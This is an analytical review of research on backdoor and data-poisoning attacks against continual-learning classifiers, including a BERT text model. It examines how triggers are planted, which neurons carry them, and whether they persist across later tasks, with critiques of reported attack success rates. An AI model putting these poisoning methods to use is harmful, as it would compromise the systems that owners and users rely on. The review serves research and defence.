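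These figures don't settle how well CBACL works. Each comes from a single training run. For DER++ under BadNets on CIFAR-100, that run gave 41%, while an average of three runs elsewhere in the paper gave 36%. All the learners also shared a pre-trained network that apparently stayed frozen, which leaves little room for an attack that works by moving features. Some of the low figures may mean that there was no backdoor at all. If the triggered test images included the attacker's target class, an accurate ten-class network that nobody had poisoned would show an ASR of about 10%, close to the 11% for GEM.

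### Poisoning at the beginning and at the end

Zhong and colleagues varied the time of the attack, which makes their study more informative about persistence. They tested 11 learners in Task-IL, Class-IL and domain-incremental learning (Domain-IL), where the classes stay the same and only the appearance of the inputs changes. The attacker took 5% of the images in one task, put a checkerboard patch on them, labelled them all as the first class of that task and added them to the training data. The backdoor was untargeted. The attacker poisoned the first task in one set of runs and the last task in another.

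The Class-IL experiments covered only six of the 11 learners, all based on replay. The main benchmark was Permuted MNIST, which has ten tasks. Each task applies its own fixed shuffle to the pixels of every digit.

In this experiment, the attacker poisoned the first task, and nine honest tasks followed. The trigger still worked after the last one and also affected images from tasks the attacker had never seen. The fall in accuracy to nearly zero, mentioned earlier, occurred with DGR. Zhong and colleagues report this figure in a passage that covers both Domain-IL and Class-IL, and they don't say which one it belongs to.

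The artificial examples help explain why the trigger lasted so well with DGR. In a separate run on Split MNIST, the attacker poisoned only the task with the digits 0 and 1. The generator learned to draw the patch along with the digits, and later drew it on twos and threes as well. The learner was therefore still training on triggered images long after the attacker had stopped poisoning the data. This still counts as persistence, although the learner was in effect re-injecting the backdoor itself. It may also explain how the backdoor kept working as new classes were added, since each later task included triggered images with old labels.

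Poisoning the last task measures only how far the trigger reaches back to older classes. The much smaller drop of about 30% also came from DGR. Zhong and colleagues suggest that because the learner protects old knowledge, the ordinary features of an old class can compete with the trigger. Yet when Umer and Polikar poisoned the last task of a DGR learner, it almost completely lost the ability to recognize an old digit. The most likely reason is that their attacker had images of the old classes and put the trigger on those, while the attacker in the other study had only images from the current task. An attack on old classes thus seems to depend heavily on access to old data, which the learner may no longer have.

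Zhong and colleagues then lowered the share of poisoned images step by step from 5% to 0.1%. For most learners, the attack remained strong above 1% and still did clear damage at 0.1%, or about 60 images per task. In Domain-IL, EWC's average accuracy on triggered images was 14% after the attacker poisoned the first task, about 80 points below that of an unpoisoned learner. The researchers also measured unpoisoned learners' accuracy on triggered images, which separates the backdoor's effect from the accuracy lost because the trigger patch covers part of a digit.

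The effect was weaker in Class-IL on photographs, where the paper tested four learners on Split CIFAR-10 and one on Split CIFAR-100. The paper attributes this to the learners forgetting so much that they forget the backdoor too, and therefore predicts that better learners will be more vulnerable. The table above gives this prediction little support. GEM had the highest clean accuracy of the table's five learners on CIFAR-100 without poison (76%), but its ASR was only about 2%. DER had a clean accuracy of 43% and an ASR of about 45%. However, the attacks in the table were targeted attacks on a frozen pre-trained network, so the prediction is still open.

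In another experiment, the attacker poisoned 1% of the images in each of the second, fifth and eighth of ten tasks. In Domain-IL, this did at least as much damage as poisoning 5% of the images in a single task, with 40% fewer poisoned images in total. Only two clean tasks followed the last poisoned one, so this was a short test of persistence.

### When access ends

A high ASR under repeated poisoning is weak evidence that the backdoor survives. Suppose every poisoned task raises the ASR to 95%, and every honest task leaves a fixed share of the ASR it started with: half in one network, 95% in another. Both networks would have the same ASR after each poisoned task, even though the backdoor fades much faster in the first.

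| | Network that retains 50% | Network that retains 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Poison in every task | 95% | 95% |
| One honest task after the last dose | 48% | 90% |
| Three honest tasks after the last dose | 12% | 81% |

The two networks look identical as long as the attacker keeps poisoning tasks. They start to behave differently only after the poisoning stops, so an experiment that ends with a poisoned task can't distinguish them.

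In the model, earlier poisoning has no lasting effect, which may be wrong. Training on the same backdoor in five tasks could make it last longer than training on it in one, just as replay helps a network retain its old classes. To test this, a researcher could poison one learner in a single task and another in five, end both attacks at the same point, and then train both on the same clean tasks. If the backdoor faded more slowly in the second learner, repeated poisoning would have made it more durable as well as renewing it.

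Access can also come and go. *Backdoor Attack in Prompt-Based Continual Learning* (2024) considers a learner that receives its data from several suppliers, one of them malicious. If the owner changes suppliers between tasks, the attacker may have to wait several tasks for another turn. Zhong and colleagues argue that a long stream of data favours the attacker anyway. If the attacker manages to poison each task with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of poisoning at least one of $n$ tasks is

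$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If an attacker independently has a $p = 0.3$ chance of poisoning each of ten tasks, the chance of poisoning at least one is about 97%. But the attacker wants the trigger to work when the model is in use. If a backdoor works for $m$ tasks, counting the poisoned one, and then fails, only poison in the last $m$ tasks matters, so the chance of a working backdoor at the end of the sequence is $1-(1-p)^m$. This is 30% if the backdoor fails at the next clean task, 66% if it lasts for three tasks, and 97% only if it lasts for all ten. An attacker with irregular access therefore still needs the backdoor to persist.

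### When the target class no longer appears

Class-IL makes re-injection harder for an attacker who can only add data. In the earlier example, the trigger makes the model classify guitars as pianos. During the next task, the owner collects pictures of saxophones and violins. To renew the backdoor, the attacker has to add a picture labelled "piano", which isn't one of that task's classes. An owner who compares the labels with the list of expected classes will find it immediately. The defence in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* begins with this check and treats any image with a label from outside the current task as suspicious.

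Umer and Polikar's Class-IL attack would fail the same check because it places images labelled "0" among eights and nines. The attack works only if the learner accepts new examples of old classes at any time. Some real systems do, because they receive old and new classes together, but the standard Class-IL benchmarks keep them separate.

Zhong and colleagues avoided the problem by taking the false label from whichever task the attacker was poisoning. On Split CIFAR-100, the attacker poisoned the second, fifth and eighth tasks, and so used three different false labels. This can maintain an untargeted backdoor, where any wrong prediction counts as success, but not a targeted one, because the poison in each task ties the trigger to a different class, and the later labels may weaken the earlier link.

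An attacker who has tampered with the loss code faces fewer obstacles, because the code creates the false examples during training and a check of the incoming data will not reveal them. The code still needs an output for the attacker's class. A Class-IL network normally keeps this output, but in Task-IL it may be inactive while the network learns another task.

### More rounds and more risk

Each time the attacker poisons another task, the owner also gets another chance to find the poison. If a check after each task detects a poisoned batch 10% of the time, and the outcomes are independent, the attacker has a 73% chance of escaping detection over three rounds and a 35% chance over ten. In practice the outcomes are not independent, because a check that misses a trigger once will probably miss it again, so the attacker's real chance over ten rounds may be higher than 35%. But a single discovery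 can undo the whole attack, since an owner who finds the trigger in the eighth task can look for it in any data that remain from the first seven, or return to an older copy of the model.

Supporters of the stronger threat models reply that repeated access is often realistic. A system that learns from a continuous stream never stops receiving data that could be poisoned. Zhong and colleagues give the example of institutions, such as hospitals, that cannot share their private data and instead take turns training one model in a repeating cycle. If one of five hospitals is malicious, its backdoor only has to survive four honest turns before the attacker can renew it, which is enough to keep the model compromised indefinitely.

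Guo and colleagues make a similar case for reused code. Developers save time and money by building on public repositories, and one project often contains several loss functions, so a malicious change is hard to notice in a review. The paper also cites more than 600 million model downloads from Hugging Face in August 2023 alone. That shows reuse is common, but downloading a model is different from running someone else's loss code, unchanged, in every update for months, which the blind task backdoor requires. A routine replacement of the training code would end the attacker's access, even if no one suspected an attack.

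If the attacker can still poison each new task, the ASR under repeated poisoning is a fair measure of the current danger. It is much less useful to an owner who has just dropped a supplier or replaced the code and must decide whether to keep the model. If the other four hospitals exclude the malicious one and keep training, the safety of their model depends on how quickly the backdoor fades without new poison.

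## Can a backdoor be kept in the neurons of one task?

An attacker who controls only one task cannot repair the backdoor later, so its survival depends on where in the network it is. The Latent Task Backdoor, which Guo and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in August 2025, is designed for such an attacker. It ties the backdoor to neurons that matter for the poisoned task, on the theory that later training will leave those neurons mostly unchanged.

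### How the attack chooses its neurons

The idea came from an experiment in which Guo and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on the five tasks of Split MNIST, then compared the neurons' values after task 1 with their values after each later task. In the third layer under LwF, a few neurons barely changed throughout the sequence. Most of the others changed, and some stayed stable for two or three tasks before shifting sharply.

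The published picture shows 49 of that layer's 400 neurons, seven from each of seven ranges of movement. This even sampling guarantees that some stable neurons appear, so the picture shows that they exist but not how common they are. Guo and colleagues also picked this layer because it was relatively stable.

An attacker with access to one task can't wait to see which neurons move. The Latent Task Backdoor therefore looks for important neurons instead of stable ones, using the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. For a weight $\theta_i$, the standard definition is

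$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{2}\right]$$

where $x$ is an image from the current task and $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $y$. The derivative measures how much the log-probability changes when the weight moves slightly, and squaring it makes rises and falls count equally. If $F_i$ is large, the network's predictions are sensitive to that weight. The full matrix also has an entry for every pair of weights, which would mean a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. The diagonal ignores the pairs and keeps one number per weight.

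Guo and colleagues compute this measure on clean images from the poisoned task. They call the result neuron importance, but their algorithm scores individual entries of $\theta$, so some of these "neurons" may be single weights.

In an invented example, a small network separates guitars from pianos using two features, a rounded body and a metal bell, each with its own weight. For this two-class network, the formula reduces to the average of $p(1-p)x_i^2$, where $p$ is the probability of "guitar" and $x_i$ is the strength of the feature. On a typical guitar picture, the rounded body has a strength of 2, the bell has a strength of 0, and $p$ is 0.9. The weight on the rounded body then scores $0.09 \times 4 = 0.36$, and the weight on the bell scores zero. The bell will matter a great deal when saxophones arrive, but the first task contains no evidence of this.

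Importance can still stand in for stability, because methods against forgetting tend to protect important weights. The link is most direct in EWC, whose penalty uses the same $F_i$. Suppose a new task pushes on weight $i$ with a gradient $g_i$, and let $c$ be the strength of the penalty. Near the old weights, EWC roughly minimises $g_i\Delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}cF_i\Delta_i^2$, so the weight moves by

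$$\Delta_i = -\frac{g_i}{c\,F_i}$$

With a penalty on changing important weights, a weight with ten times the importance moves a tenth as far under the same gradient from the new task. A-GEM has no such penalty, but the training steps it corrects are probably those that change important weights. In both cases, a large enough gradient from the new task will still move an important weight.

After choosing a subset of the important neurons, the attacker trains the network to classify triggered images as the target class and adjusts the chosen neurons to respond to the trigger. Another loss term keeps accuracy on clean images acceptable. The attack uses a larger share of the important neurons against replay methods, whose weights drift more. An attacker who releases pre-trained weights would therefore have to guess which kind of learner the victim will use.

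### Do the important neurons stay still?

Guo and colleagues compared how much 200 important neurons and randomly chosen ones changed as the network learned further tasks. In the main text, the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average, about a seventh of the 0.36 for random neurons. In the appendix, which gives results for ResNet18 with A-GEM on Split CIFAR-10, they changed by 0.30, a third of the 0.90 for random neurons.

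In the appendix figures, the random neurons had moved 1.46 from their values at the end of task 1 after the fifth task. That was about 6.35 times as far as the important neurons, which had therefore moved roughly 0.23. The random neurons had kept drifting, while the important ones were no further from their task 1 values than their average of 0.30. This is good evidence for the attack, especially because A-GEM doesn't directly penalise changes to important weights.

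Small changes to sensitive weights can still do a lot of damage. The earlier expansion of the loss showed that damage grows with the curvature times the square of the change. A weight that moves a third as far as another causes just as much damage if the loss is nine times as curved in its direction. Selecting weights by Fisher importance picks those where the clean loss is steeply curved, and the backdoor loss may be steeply curved there too. The backdoor itself therefore needs to be measured along with the distances the weights move.

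Guo and colleagues also found that the important neurons of different tasks overlapped by at most 6.4%. They take this to mean that later tasks make little use of the neurons that earlier tasks depend on. The figure is hard to judge without knowing how much overlap chance would produce. If each task's important neurons were a random 2% of the network, about 2% of one task's set would also appear in another's. An overlap of 6.4% would then be small but about three times what chance predicts, which would suggest that tasks tend to share important neurons.

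Low overlap doesn't imply stability either. Training on a new task changes any weight with a nonzero gradient, including many that end up contributing little, so it can alter a neuron that the new task doesn't depend on. The comparison of distances is more relevant to persistence than the overlap because it measures the change directly.

### The success rates and the random-neuron control

Guo and colleagues tested six learners on two networks and three datasets, usually planting the backdoor in the first task. The ASR was 90% or higher in 26 of the 36 combinations and never fell below 82%. These are the results for ResNet18 on Split CIFAR-10, in per cent:

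| Learner | ASR | Clean accuracy with attack | Clean accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI | 90 | 80 | 81 |
| EWC | 90 | 82 | 86 |
| XdG | 82 | 78 | 86 |
| LwF | 90 | 83 | 88 |
| DGR | 89 | 63 | 64 |
| A-GEM | 93 | 88 | 91 |

XdG (context-dependent gating) activates a different set of neurons for each task. The attack lowered clean accuracy by between one point (for SI and DGR) and eight points (for XdG). The ASR figures appear to be averages over the tasks, which would give them the same weakness as the averages for ordinary attacks discussed earlier.

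Results for single tasks are more informative. In one test, a network based on the language model BERT learned to sort newsgroup messages in ten tasks of two topics each. The attacker made it classify hockey messages as baseball when they contained a baseball player's name. The ASR averaged 93% and was lowest after the last task, at 85%, so the backdoor weakened over nine clean tasks but still usually worked. Image classifiers showed a similarly slow decline. With EWC on the ten tasks of Permuted MNIST, the ASR fell by an average of less than 1.4 points per task, which could still add up to about 12 points over nine tasks.

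The most useful test of the theory about neurons is a control in which the attacker used randomly selected neurons instead of important ones. Guo and colleagues ran it with A-GEM on Split CIFAR-10, using ResNet18 and twenty random seeds. The loss on triggered images stayed low through all five tasks when the attacker used the important neurons, but rose sharply from the second task onwards when the attacker used random ones. The learner and the sequence of tasks were the same in both cases, so the choice of neurons must have caused the difference.

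However, they report this control as a loss rather than an ASR. A higher loss means the network gives the attacker's class a lower probability, but it can still classify an image as "cat" when that probability falls from 99% to 55%. The curves therefore show that the backdoor faded much faster in the random version, but not on what share of triggered images the attack stopped working. The control also doesn't explain why the choice of neurons mattered. Important neurons may have preserved the backdoor because they changed less, or because they had a stronger influence on the output to begin with. A control that matched neurons for importance but let their stability vary could separate these explanations.

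### Which setting did they test?

The experiments use XdG, and EWC reaches near-perfect accuracy on Split MNIST. Both facts suggest that these are Task-IL results. But Guo and colleagues describe the setting only as "task-based", and the code they built on, from the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues, could also have been used for Class-IL. The GMvandeVen GitHub account describes its continual-learning code as covering three scenarios, and its list of methods includes all six learners from the attack experiments.

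The case for Task-IL is therefore an inference, though a strong one, supported by EWC's accuracy on Split CIFAR-10. Without an attack, EWC reached 85% with the smaller network and 86% with ResNet18, far above the 21% it scored in Class-IL even on the easier Split MNIST.

The ranking of the learners also fits Task-IL. EWC beat DGR by 26 points on the smaller network and 22 on ResNet18, whereas in Class-IL the methods that replay old examples usually do far better than EWC. DGR's 59% on the smaller network is little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, as in Task-IL, but would be surprisingly high for choosing among ten, as in Class-IL.

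The main results very probably come from Task-IL, but the setting of one experiment is unclear. Guo and colleagues used an orange ball as a physical trigger and took 200 photographs of objects with the ball beside them. The attack was meant to make the network classify birds, cars and dogs as cats, and its ASR was 86% with LwF and 82% with DGR. Each task in Split CIFAR-10 has only two classes, so a network given the task identity could have classified at most one of these three classes as cats. The heat maps discussed earlier are also puzzling, because they show a dog classified as a cat, while another part of the paper describes the classes of task 1 as airplanes and cars. Perhaps the order of the classes varied between experiments, or the physical test did not use the task identity.

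The attack also succeeds more easily in a two-class task. The trigger only has to raise the target class's score above that of one other class, and a network that guessed at random on triggered images would give an ASR of about 50%, compared with 10% if it had ten classes to choose from.

### Separate neurons and shared classes

The argument that a backdoor can persist depends on the assumptions that different tasks use largely separate neurons, that important neurons change little during later training, and that stable neurons keep the network's output stable. Class-IL makes all three assumptions less likely to hold.

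A rounded body was enough to tell guitars from pianos, but violins have one too, so a Class-IL network must combine that feature with others or change it. If the learner replays old guitars beside the new violins, the training signal for telling them apart passes directly through the guitar neurons. An overlap of 6.4% in a network that never had to make such comparisons is therefore weak evidence about the overlap in one that does.

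Even in the original experiments, separate neurons seem to have given the attacker little advantage. Averaged over the two networks and three datasets, the ASR was about 90% for both XdG and A-GEM, although XdG separates tasks by design and so should suit this attack better than any other learner. The lowest single result came from XdG. Gating may also hinder the attack, since an image from a later task activates a different set of neurons and may bypass some of those that carry the backdoor. The experiments don't show whether gating helped the attack more than it hindered it.

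### Pressure on the important neurons

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* (ICML 2026) reports that the most advanced existing attack assumes that "task-critical neurons remain stable", and that this assumption fails in Class-IL. The abstract doesn't name the attack, but the description fits the Latent Task Backdoor. It calls the assumption implicit, although Guo and colleagues stated it and tried to support it with measurements.

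The abstract gives no figures for how far the neurons moved, and it doesn't name the learners or the baseline for comparison. It reports that representative earlier attacks degraded substantially after sequential learning. The paper introduces a rival attack, PBTO, as the first persistent targeted backdoor for Class-IL, so its authors had a reason to look for weaknesses in the older one. An independent replication would make their claim more convincing.

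There are good reasons to expect the result, though. Let $a_j$ be the activation of a neuron that feeds the output layer and $v_{cj}$ the weight from that neuron to class $c$. For a training image of class $y$, the gradient of the ordinary classification loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_{cj}} = \big(p_c - \mathbb{1}[c=y]\big)\,a_j$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$ and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[c=y]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. A positive value in the bracket means that training lowers the score of the class. In an invented example, the network sees its first picture of a saxophone after learning pianos and guitars:

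| Class | Probability, Class-IL | Bracket, Class-IL | Probability, Task-IL | Bracket, Task-IL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano (attacker's class) | 70% | +0.70 | inactive | 0 |
| Guitar | 28% | +0.28 | inactive | 0 |
| Saxophone (true class) | 1% | −0.99 | 50% | −0.50 |
| Violin | 1% | +0.01 | 50% | +0.50 |

In Class-IL, training on the saxophone picture strongly lowers the piano score, because the network at first classifies almost everything as an old class. The gradient from this correction changes the weights of every neuron active on the picture and propagates back into earlier layers. In Task-IL, training on the picture does not lower the piano score, so this gradient is absent.

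The factor $a_j$ is a problem for an attacker who relies on importance. A neuron that responded only to the trigger would have an activation of zero on the owner's pictures, so these gradients would not change its output weights. But neurons with high Fisher importance affect predictions on ordinary images, so they are often active on them. If new classes resemble old ones, these neurons will probably respond to the new pictures too, and the push on old classes will change their output weights.

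Under EWC, a weight with five times the usual importance moves as far as an ordinary weight if the new task pushes on it five times as hard. Replay partly offsets this pressure because each replayed example of a piano raises the piano score again, but it may restore the response to pianos without restoring the response to the trigger.

### Stable neurons in a changing network

Suppose the owner's training did leave the chosen neurons alone. The backdoor could still fail, because a neuron's output depends on more than its own weights. It computes

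$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_k w_{jk}\,h_k\Big)$$

where the $w_{jk}$ are its incoming weights, the $h_k$ are signals from the layer below, and $\phi$ is a fixed function. Changes in the lower layers alter the $h_k$, and with them $a_j$, even if no $w_{jk}$ has moved. The output layer then passes $a_j$ on to the classes through weights of its own, and in Class-IL each new class adds another set.

In the next invented example, a single neuron carries the backdoor. It multiplies the trigger's signal from the layer below by 2, and its activation goes into the piano score unchanged. All three rows show a guitar with the trigger on it, and the neuron's own weights stay the same throughout.

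| Situation | Signal from below | Neuron's activation | Piano | Guitar | Violin | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the poisoned task | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | none | Piano |
| Lower layer has drifted | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | none | Guitar |
| No drift, violin class added | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 7.2 | Violin |

In the second row, drift in the layer below is enough to break the attack, and it would also do so in Task-IL. In the third row, the violin unit has learned a weight of 1.2 on the same neuron, because that neuron also responds to rounded bodies. The trigger now raises the violin score more than the piano score. In Class-IL, putting a backdoor in an important neuron is risky because the output units for new classes may also rely on that neuron.

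Related evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a trained model without tampering with its training. *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues) reports that existing examples often fail after Class-IL updates and attributes this to drift. This evidence is indirect because the network was never trained to respond to those examples. A backdoor that an attacker trained into the weights could last longer.

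### A test on class-incremental benchmarks

*Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* includes its own version of the Latent Task Backdoor among its test attacks. As in the tests of CBACL, the attacker poisoned every task, which should have made the attack easier than the original design with one poisoned task. The table shows the ASR in per cent after the last task, averaged over all tasks:

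| Learner | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 9 | 31 | 35 |
| DER++ | 16 | 42 | 30 |
| ER-ACE | 25 | 11 | 68 |
| GEM | 18 | 15 | 20 |
| A-GEM | 20 | 39 | 40 |

Both studies tested A-GEM on Split CIFAR-10, which allows the clearest comparison. Guo and colleagues reported an ASR of 93% with a clean accuracy of 88%. Here the ASR was 20% with a clean accuracy of 85%, so the learner had not simply forgotten its classes. DER's ASR of 9% is so low that there may have been no backdoor at all, as with GEM under CBACL.

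The attack did no better than BadNets on the two CIFAR datasets taken together. Averaged over the five learners, its ASR on CIFAR-10 was 18%, against 32% for BadNets, while on CIFAR-100 both averaged about 27%. On Tiny-ImageNet it averaged 39%, against 20% for BadNets, but most of that lead came from ER-ACE. Without that learner, the averages were 31% and 25%. With ER-ACE, the attack reached an ASR of 68%, but clean accuracy fell from 65% to 37%, a loss that an owner would probably notice.

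These results fit the argument that a backdoor in important neurons loses its protection in Class-IL, but they can't establish it. The frozen pre-trained network left the attacker few trainable neurons to choose from and kept the lower layers from drifting, whereas Guo and colleagues trained their networks throughout. The description of the re-implemented attack also omits how it identified stable neurons, and a poor choice could account for a low ASR. Some of the clean accuracies from these single runs look erratic. For example, DER++ scored 62% on CIFAR-100 under this attack but 40% without poison.

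A cleaner test would poison one network with the original method, then train two copies of it on the same later tasks, one as Task-IL and the other as Class-IL. To find why the backdoor fails, researchers would measure the change in the important neurons, their activations on triggered images and the ASR after each task. If the neurons barely changed in either run but the ASR fell only in Class-IL, competition from the new classes would be the likely cause. If the neurons changed much more in Class-IL, that would give the ICML paper's criticism the numerical evidence its abstract lacks.

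## What becomes of a backdoor planted in a pre-trained model?

When a model learns a new class, that class can score higher than the target class of an ordinary backdoor and stop the attack. In *Incremental Learning, Incremental Backdoor Threats* (2022), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues designed a backdoor that depends on this competition between classes. It has little effect in the model the attacker releases but starts to work when the owner adds a class.

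The attacker trains a classifier and publishes it for others to download. The attacker controls all the training before release and none afterwards. An owner who downloads the model extends it with their own clean data, and the attacker doesn't know which classes the owner will add.

An earlier attack required the attacker to guess which classes the owner would add later. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) describes a "latent" backdoor for transfer learning, where an owner adapts a model to a new task and does not need it to keep performing the old one. The attacker picks a class that the owner may add, say violins, collects pictures of it and trains the model to link the trigger to that class. They then remove the class from the output layer before releasing the model. The link becomes active if the owner adds violins, but the attack presumably fails if the owner adds only saxophones. Jiang and colleagues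 note that fine-tuning the whole network on clean data can remove this backdoor. Their own attack does not require a guess, but the attacker cannot choose the target class.

### Lowering every old score

Suppose the released model recognises guitars, pianos and drums, and gives a picture of a guitar the logits 8, 3 and 1. The attacker has trained it to lower all three logits by 20 when the trigger is present. The owner then adds a violin class, whose output unit gives the same picture a logit of −1.

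| Picture | Guitar | Piano | Drum | Violin (new) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guitar, before the extension | 8 | 3 | 1 | none | Guitar |
| Guitar with trigger, before | −12 | −17 | −19 | none | Guitar |
| Guitar, after the extension | 8 | 3 | 1 | −1 | Guitar |
| Guitar with trigger, after | −12 | −17 | −19 | −1 | Violin |

Before the extension, the trigger doesn't even change the model's probabilities. If $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and $d$ is the reduction, then

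$$\frac{e^{z_c-d}}{\sum_k e^{z_k-d}} = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

because the factor $e^{-d}$ cancels. A new class breaks this balance, since its own logit does not fall. The attack succeeds on an image whenever

$$d > \max_{\text{old}} z - \max_{\text{new}} z$$

where both logits are those without the reduction. In the example the right-hand side is $8-(-1)=9$, so a reduction of 20 leaves 11 to spare. An owner who found that the model said "violin" too often might lower every violin score by 3.5, a correction that revived the ordinary backdoor in an earlier example. Here the triggered guitar would still come out as a violin, with −4.5 against −12.

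Supplying the task identity would defeat this attack. The model would then choose only among the first task's classes, guitar, piano and drum, and guitar would still rank first despite the lowered scores. The Latent Task Backdoor shows the opposite pattern, with its best results in what was probably Task-IL.

A second new class shows why the attacker cannot choose the wrong answer. Suppose the owner adds saxophones as well as violins:

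| Picture with trigger | Highest old score | Violin | Saxophone | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guitar | −12 | −1 | −3 | Violin |
| Drum | −12 | −5 | −2 | Saxophone |

The attacker arranged the low scores in the first column of numbers, but the owner's training produced the other two columns after the attacker had gone. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest planting several triggers in the hope that one leads to a useful class, but they leave the idea for future work.

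### One neuron or the whole network

Jiang and colleagues built two versions of the attack. The basic version fine-tunes the network so that the trigger lowers all the scores, without assigning the effect to any particular neuron. The neuron-level version uses a single neuron in the last layer before the output. The trigger makes this neuron highly active, and the neuron has the same negative weight to every old class. Each new class gets a new weight from this neuron, which the owner's training then adjusts. ResNet18 has 512 neurons in that layer, so altering one reduces accuracy only slightly.

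With several new classes, they found that triggered images went to the class with the largest weight from the poisoned neuron. Suppose the trigger gives the neuron an activation of 5. A weight of 0.5 adds 2.5 to the violin score, while a weight of −0.3 takes 1.5 from the saxophone score, so violin gains four points over saxophone on every triggered image. The neuron-level version may therefore send nearly all triggered images to one class and look targeted, although the attacker could not have predicted which class.

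This use of a neuron depends less on later training than the Latent Task Backdoor does, because the neuron only has to keep pushing the old classes down rather than keep one chosen class ahead of all the others. Jiang and colleagues expect the neuron's output weights to stay essentially unchanged because these weights don't affect the choice among old classes.

That argument is weaker once a new class exists, because the same weights then affect the choice between old and new classes. The neuron is also active on ordinary images, so later training tends to change its weights, as it does in the Latent Task Backdoor. New violin pictures would strengthen the backdoor by pushing the old classes' weights further down, while replayed guitar pictures would weaken it for guitars. Which effect is larger probably depends on the learner, and Jiang and colleagues don't report how far the weights moved.

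### The results after one extension

They tested both versions on CIFAR-10, on photographed house numbers (SVHN) and on German traffic signs (GTSRB), using ResNet18 for the first two and the larger ResNet34 for the signs. Each model started with some of the dataset's classes, and the owner added the rest in a single extension. The owner used one of two methods. In full fine-tuning, they had all the original images and retrained the whole network on old and new data together. With EEIL, they had only 2,000 stored images of the old classes. The last four columns give the ASR in per cent:

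| Dataset | Classes | Basic, full fine-tuning | Basic, EEIL | Neuron-level, full fine-tuning | Neuron-level, EEIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9 to 10 | 79.8 | 99.2 | 99.95 | 100 |
| SVHN | 8 to 10 | 77.6 | 100 | 95.8 | 100 |
| GTSRB | 38 to 43 | 99.95 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On clean images, the extended models' accuracy was within one percentage point of the accuracy of models without the backdoor. When a random patch replaced the trigger, the attack success rate was between 0.8% and 6.7%, so covering a corner of the image does not explain the effect.

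Full fine-tuning weakened the basic version on two datasets, where the attack failed on more than a fifth of triggered images. Either drift or competition could explain the gap, and the ASR alone isn't enough to tell which. The fine-tuned model may have drifted further because it was trained without the small steps and distillation that EEIL uses. It was also trained on all the old images, which lowers the new unit's scores on them, as replay did in the earlier violin example. The trigger then has to lower the old scores further before the new class wins.

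The trigger also had some effect before the extension, so the backdoor was only partly dormant. The effect was largest on traffic signs, the dataset with the most classes, where an unpoisoned model classified 92% of triggered images correctly, compared with 73% for the basic version and 82% for the neuron-level version. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 87%, 80% and 86%. The trigger evidently did not lower every class's score by the same amount. In the guitar example, if the guitar score fell by 20 but the piano score by only 14, piano would score −11 and guitar −12, so the model would choose piano.

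No experiment shows the real trigger to an unpoisoned model that has been extended in the same way. This control is needed because the attacker tunes the trigger to the model, and a tuned patch can sometimes fool a network that has no backdoor. A random patch does not test for this. Before the extension, the patch lowered the unpoisoned models' accuracy by only about three points on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and less than one on SVHN. This suggests that the patch itself does little, so the backdoor very probably accounts for most of the ASR.

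### What counted as a success?

Jiang and colleagues define the ASR as the share of triggered images that the model assigns to a wrong class, but their figures don't fit this definition. After EEIL on CIFAR-10, the model with the basic backdoor misclassified 14% of clean images, and its ASR with a random patch was 6%. A random patch is unlikely to make images easier to recognise, so under this definition the ASR should have been at least about 14%. The same mismatch appears in all twelve combinations of dataset, attack and learner.

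They probably counted only images that the model assigned to a new class, which is how they describe the attack's aim elsewhere in the paper. Calling a cat a dog would then not count, because both are old classes. Or they may have left out images that the model already got wrong without a patch.

The ASRs also depend on the choice of test images, which for CIFAR-10 appear to have come only from the nine old classes. Each released model was built from the first classes in the dataset, so the class added to CIFAR-10 was presumably "truck", the last in the usual order. The model should still classify a triggered picture of a truck as a truck, because the truck score does not fall. Trucks make up a tenth of the test images, so an attack that does not affect them could make the model wrong on at most about 90% of the whole set, but three of the four ASRs on CIFAR-10 were 99% or higher.

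If this reading is right, the ASR is better evidence than a count of all errors, which forgetting can inflate. But it makes the CIFAR-10 results easy to misread. That experiment added only one class, trucks, so every successful attack makes the model classify an image as a truck, and an untargeted attack looks exactly like a targeted one with a success rate near 100%. The model's owner, rather than the attacker, chose the truck class. The SVHN and GTSRB experiments are more informative because they added two and five classes, but Jiang and colleagues don't report how the triggered images were divided among the new classes.

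The same reasoning suggests that inputs from new classes are mostly safe. A triggered violin image might have a violin score of 7 and a saxophone score of 2, with every old class far below. The model would still classify it as a violin, so the trigger wouldn't help an attacker who wanted the model to miss violins. If all classes are equally common among the inputs, a perfect attack can affect 9 of 10 inputs in the CIFAR-10 experiment and 38 of 43 in the traffic-sign experiment. In a model released with ten classes and later extended to a hundred, it could affect only 10% of inputs, although the ASR on images of the original classes would still be 100%.

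### After a second extension

Jiang and colleagues extended each model only once, so the effect of a longer sequence has to be inferred. Suppose the owner of the instrument classifier adds violins first and cellos later. Neither class has the reduction. A triggered guitar with an old score of −12, a violin score of −1 and a cello score of 1 is now misclassified as a cello instead of a violin. On such images, an untargeted ASR would stay at 100%, while an ASR that counted only violins would fall to zero.

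Adding classes helps this attack because each new class can beat the lowered scores, but drift may weaken it by shrinking the reduction. In the example, the attack works only if the reduction exceeds 9. If each extension took 4 points off the reduction, it would fall from 20 to 16, then 12, then 8. The attack would then fail after the third extension, unless a new class scored high enough to win despite the smaller reduction.

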